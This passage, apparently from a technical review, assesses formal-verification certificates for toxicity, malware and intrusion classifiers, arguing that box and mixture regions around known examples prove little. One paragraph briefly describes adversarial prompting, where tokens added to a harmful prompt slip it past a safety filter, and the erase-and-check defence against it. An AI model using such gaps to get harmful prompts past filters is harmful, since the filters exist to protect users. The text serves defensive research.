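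Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that the SAT answers reflect real misses and not just boxes that are too large. The scores do suggest this, though someone should read the texts, since a machine-generated dataset can contain wrong labels. But running the classifier on the 10,000 texts finds the same misses without a verifier and shows which texts they are. The misses are unsurprising even for Llama, which caught all 100 harmful test texts, because the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after such a result is still about 3%.

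The cause is less clear for the clusters because the clustering algorithm can leave outliers unassigned. Kezins and colleagues do not say whether the low-scoring texts were in a box.

A box could in principle reveal more than its samples do, but only in part of its volume. The convex hull of the samples is the smallest convex set that contains them. Every point in it is a weighted average of samples, with weights λ_i that are not negative and add up to 1. Because z is linear,

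z(Σ λ_i x_i) = Σ λ_i z(x_i) ≥ the lowest z(x_i).

When the last layer is linear, the lowest score in the convex hull of the samples is the lowest score among the samples themselves. Casadio and colleagues regard the hull as the ideal shape, but constructing it in many dimensions takes far too long. With a linear last layer, testing the samples gives the hull's exact lowest score without constructing it.

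Verifying the box adds to testing the texts only in the part of the box outside their hull. Suppose two harmful texts have the representations (0, 1) and (1, 0), and let w = (1, 1), b = 0 and the threshold be z = 0.5. Both texts have z = 1, and so does every point on the line segment between them, which is their hull. The box around them is the unit square, where z falls to 0 at the corner (0, 0). The verifier therefore returns SAT even though the classifier gets both texts right, and the corner may not correspond to any text. If the box were rotated by 45 degrees, it would shrink to the line segment and the verifier would return UNSAT.

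Rotation can't remove the empty corners in general, and the problem they cause grows with the number of dimensions, d. Suppose the coordinates are independent, equally spread and equally weighted. Among 10,000 samples, the lowest z is about four standard deviations below the average. The worst corner of the box combines the lowest value on every axis, so its z is √d times as far below the average as the lowest sample's. That is 28 times as far for 768 dimensions and 64 times for 4,096. A classifier could therefore catch all 10,000 texts by a comfortable margin and still fail verification.

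An oracle would normally decide whether such a counterexample is a real false negative, but it can't here, because a representation compresses the whole text and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a point back into words. Some low-scoring points in GPT-2's box may well belong to benign texts. An UNSAT answer for that box would even be a bad sign, since it would mean the classifier flags every benign text whose representation falls inside.

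The linear last layer also means that the representations labelled negative are exactly those on one side of the flat boundary where σ(w·x + b) = θ. Nobody knows which of these come from harmful texts, and a box around known examples doesn't identify them. A developer who wants to locate misses would learn more by collecting harmful texts that score below the threshold and looking for what they have in common.

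### What the mixture figures assume

Kezins and colleagues also replace the box with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of K bell-shaped components, which they fit to the 10,000 representations. Within each component z is normally distributed, because a linear function of normal variables is normal. If component c has weight π_c, and z has mean m_c and standard deviation s_c in it, the share of the mixture above the threshold is

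Σ π_c·[1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c)], with t = ln(θ/(1 − θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Classifier | Components | Mixture share, optimal threshold | Harmful test texts caught, same threshold | Mixture share, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 55% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

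Kezins and colleagues call these shares probabilistic certificates. The calculation is exact for texts drawn from the fitted mixture, but real toxic texts may not follow that mixture. BERT's share is 100%, yet it still misses at least one of the texts used to fit the mixture, which scores 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13.

Llama's 80% looks too low. All 100 toxic texts in the test scored at least 0.80, but if a fifth of toxic texts scored below that, the chance of 100 random ones all reaching it would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. So either the mixture fits badly or those 100 texts are unrepresentative. A bad fit is plausible because Llama has too many dimensions for a full covariance matrix, so Kezins and colleagues used a diagonal one. A diagonal matrix ignores correlations between coordinates and can therefore get the spread of z wrong.

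BERT's mixture has a single component with a full covariance matrix, so the method amounts to fitting one bell curve to 10,000 values of z. A share of 55% puts the centre of the curve only 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold, which is why the share is so sensitive to the threshold. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts reach the threshold would be simpler and would not require any assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on the counted share is at most one percentage point.

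### Smaller boxes around single sentences

A more modest claim is that a classifier still catches a known sentence when someone rewords it. Casadio and colleagues studied two tasks where a miss could have consequences: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot, and recognising medical questions. They generated variants of each sentence with typing errors, changed words or rephrasings, and drew a rotated box around the embeddings of the sentence and its variants. Their classifier takes embeddings of 30 numbers and has a hidden layer of 128 neurons.

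They compared these boxes with purely geometric ones. "Proved" is the share of boxes in which the verifier ERAN proved that every point is labelled positive. "Variants inside" is the share of newly generated variants that fall into any box, proved or not.

| Boxes | Robot questions: proved | Variants inside | Medical questions: proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
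| ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Around each sentence's variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest boxes are easy to prove but almost empty. For the medical questions they contain 10 of 11,209 variants, so proving one establishes little more than testing the original sentence. Casadio and colleagues could never prove a single box for the whole class, even after shrinking it to exclude all known negative sentences. They consider boxes that contain sentences of the other class unsuitable for verification. Splitting the class into as many as 250 clusters raised the proved share to at most about 4%. Given these results, an UNSAT answer for the much larger representations in the study by Kezins and colleagues would have been surprising.

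The boxes around variants are the best compromise. The complete verifier Marabou proved 11.7% of them for the robot questions and 61.6% for the medical ones, more than ERAN, which is incomplete. Casadio and colleagues also found that training a network on the worst points in such boxes makes more of the boxes provable. However, the variants used for counting were made with the same kinds of change as those used to build the boxes, so less predictable rewordings may fall outside the boxes more often.

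Chen and colleagues make a similar claim about a whole transformer instead of a small network on top of fixed embeddings, with certificates that cover half of the sentences in their toxicity test. The word substitutions they allow for depend on lists of related words that experts have to curate and keep up to date, so the certificates don't cover new ways of expressing the same thing.

A guarantee can also apply to the text itself. The erase-and-check method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* removes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. This protects against added tokens up to a fixed number, but it doesn't help with a harmful prompt that the filter misses without any additions.

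### Malware and network intrusions

Similar difficulties arise with security classifiers, even when their inputs are numbers. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified malware classifiers that take 2,381 features of a file, such as its size, its entropy and whether it has a debug section. The networks had only 16, four or no hidden neurons. A network without hidden neurons is linear up to its output, so the closed-form minimum would give an exact answer for every box.

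Choosing boxes that make sense was harder. A debug section is either present or absent, so a slightly changed value of that feature describes no possible file. Some features range from 0 to 1 and others reach billions, so one perturbation size for all of them would mean little. Robinette and colleagues therefore chose perturbations by type of feature. With 100 files, four groups of features and three sizes, this gave 1,200 queries. A counterexample that corresponds to a working file could be labelled by running the file in an isolated environment, which isn't possible for a point in a toxicity classifier's last layer. But someone would first have to build a file with exactly those features.

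A proof around known malware would also not cover new kinds of malware. Measurements on network intrusion detectors suggest that this gap can be large. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four detectors on altered versions of known attacks and on attack families left out of training. The detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the known attacks under the strongest alterations. For the unfamiliar families, average detection fell to 76.2% with a random forest, 40.2% with boosted decision trees, 25.8% with a convolutional network and 22.8% with a transformer.

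These are test results, not proofs, but a verifier checking only regions around known attacks would have missed the same gap. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent limit for text. Their regions come from toxic statements, so no region or certificate covers privacy violations, help with self-harm, or requests about chemical or biological weapons.
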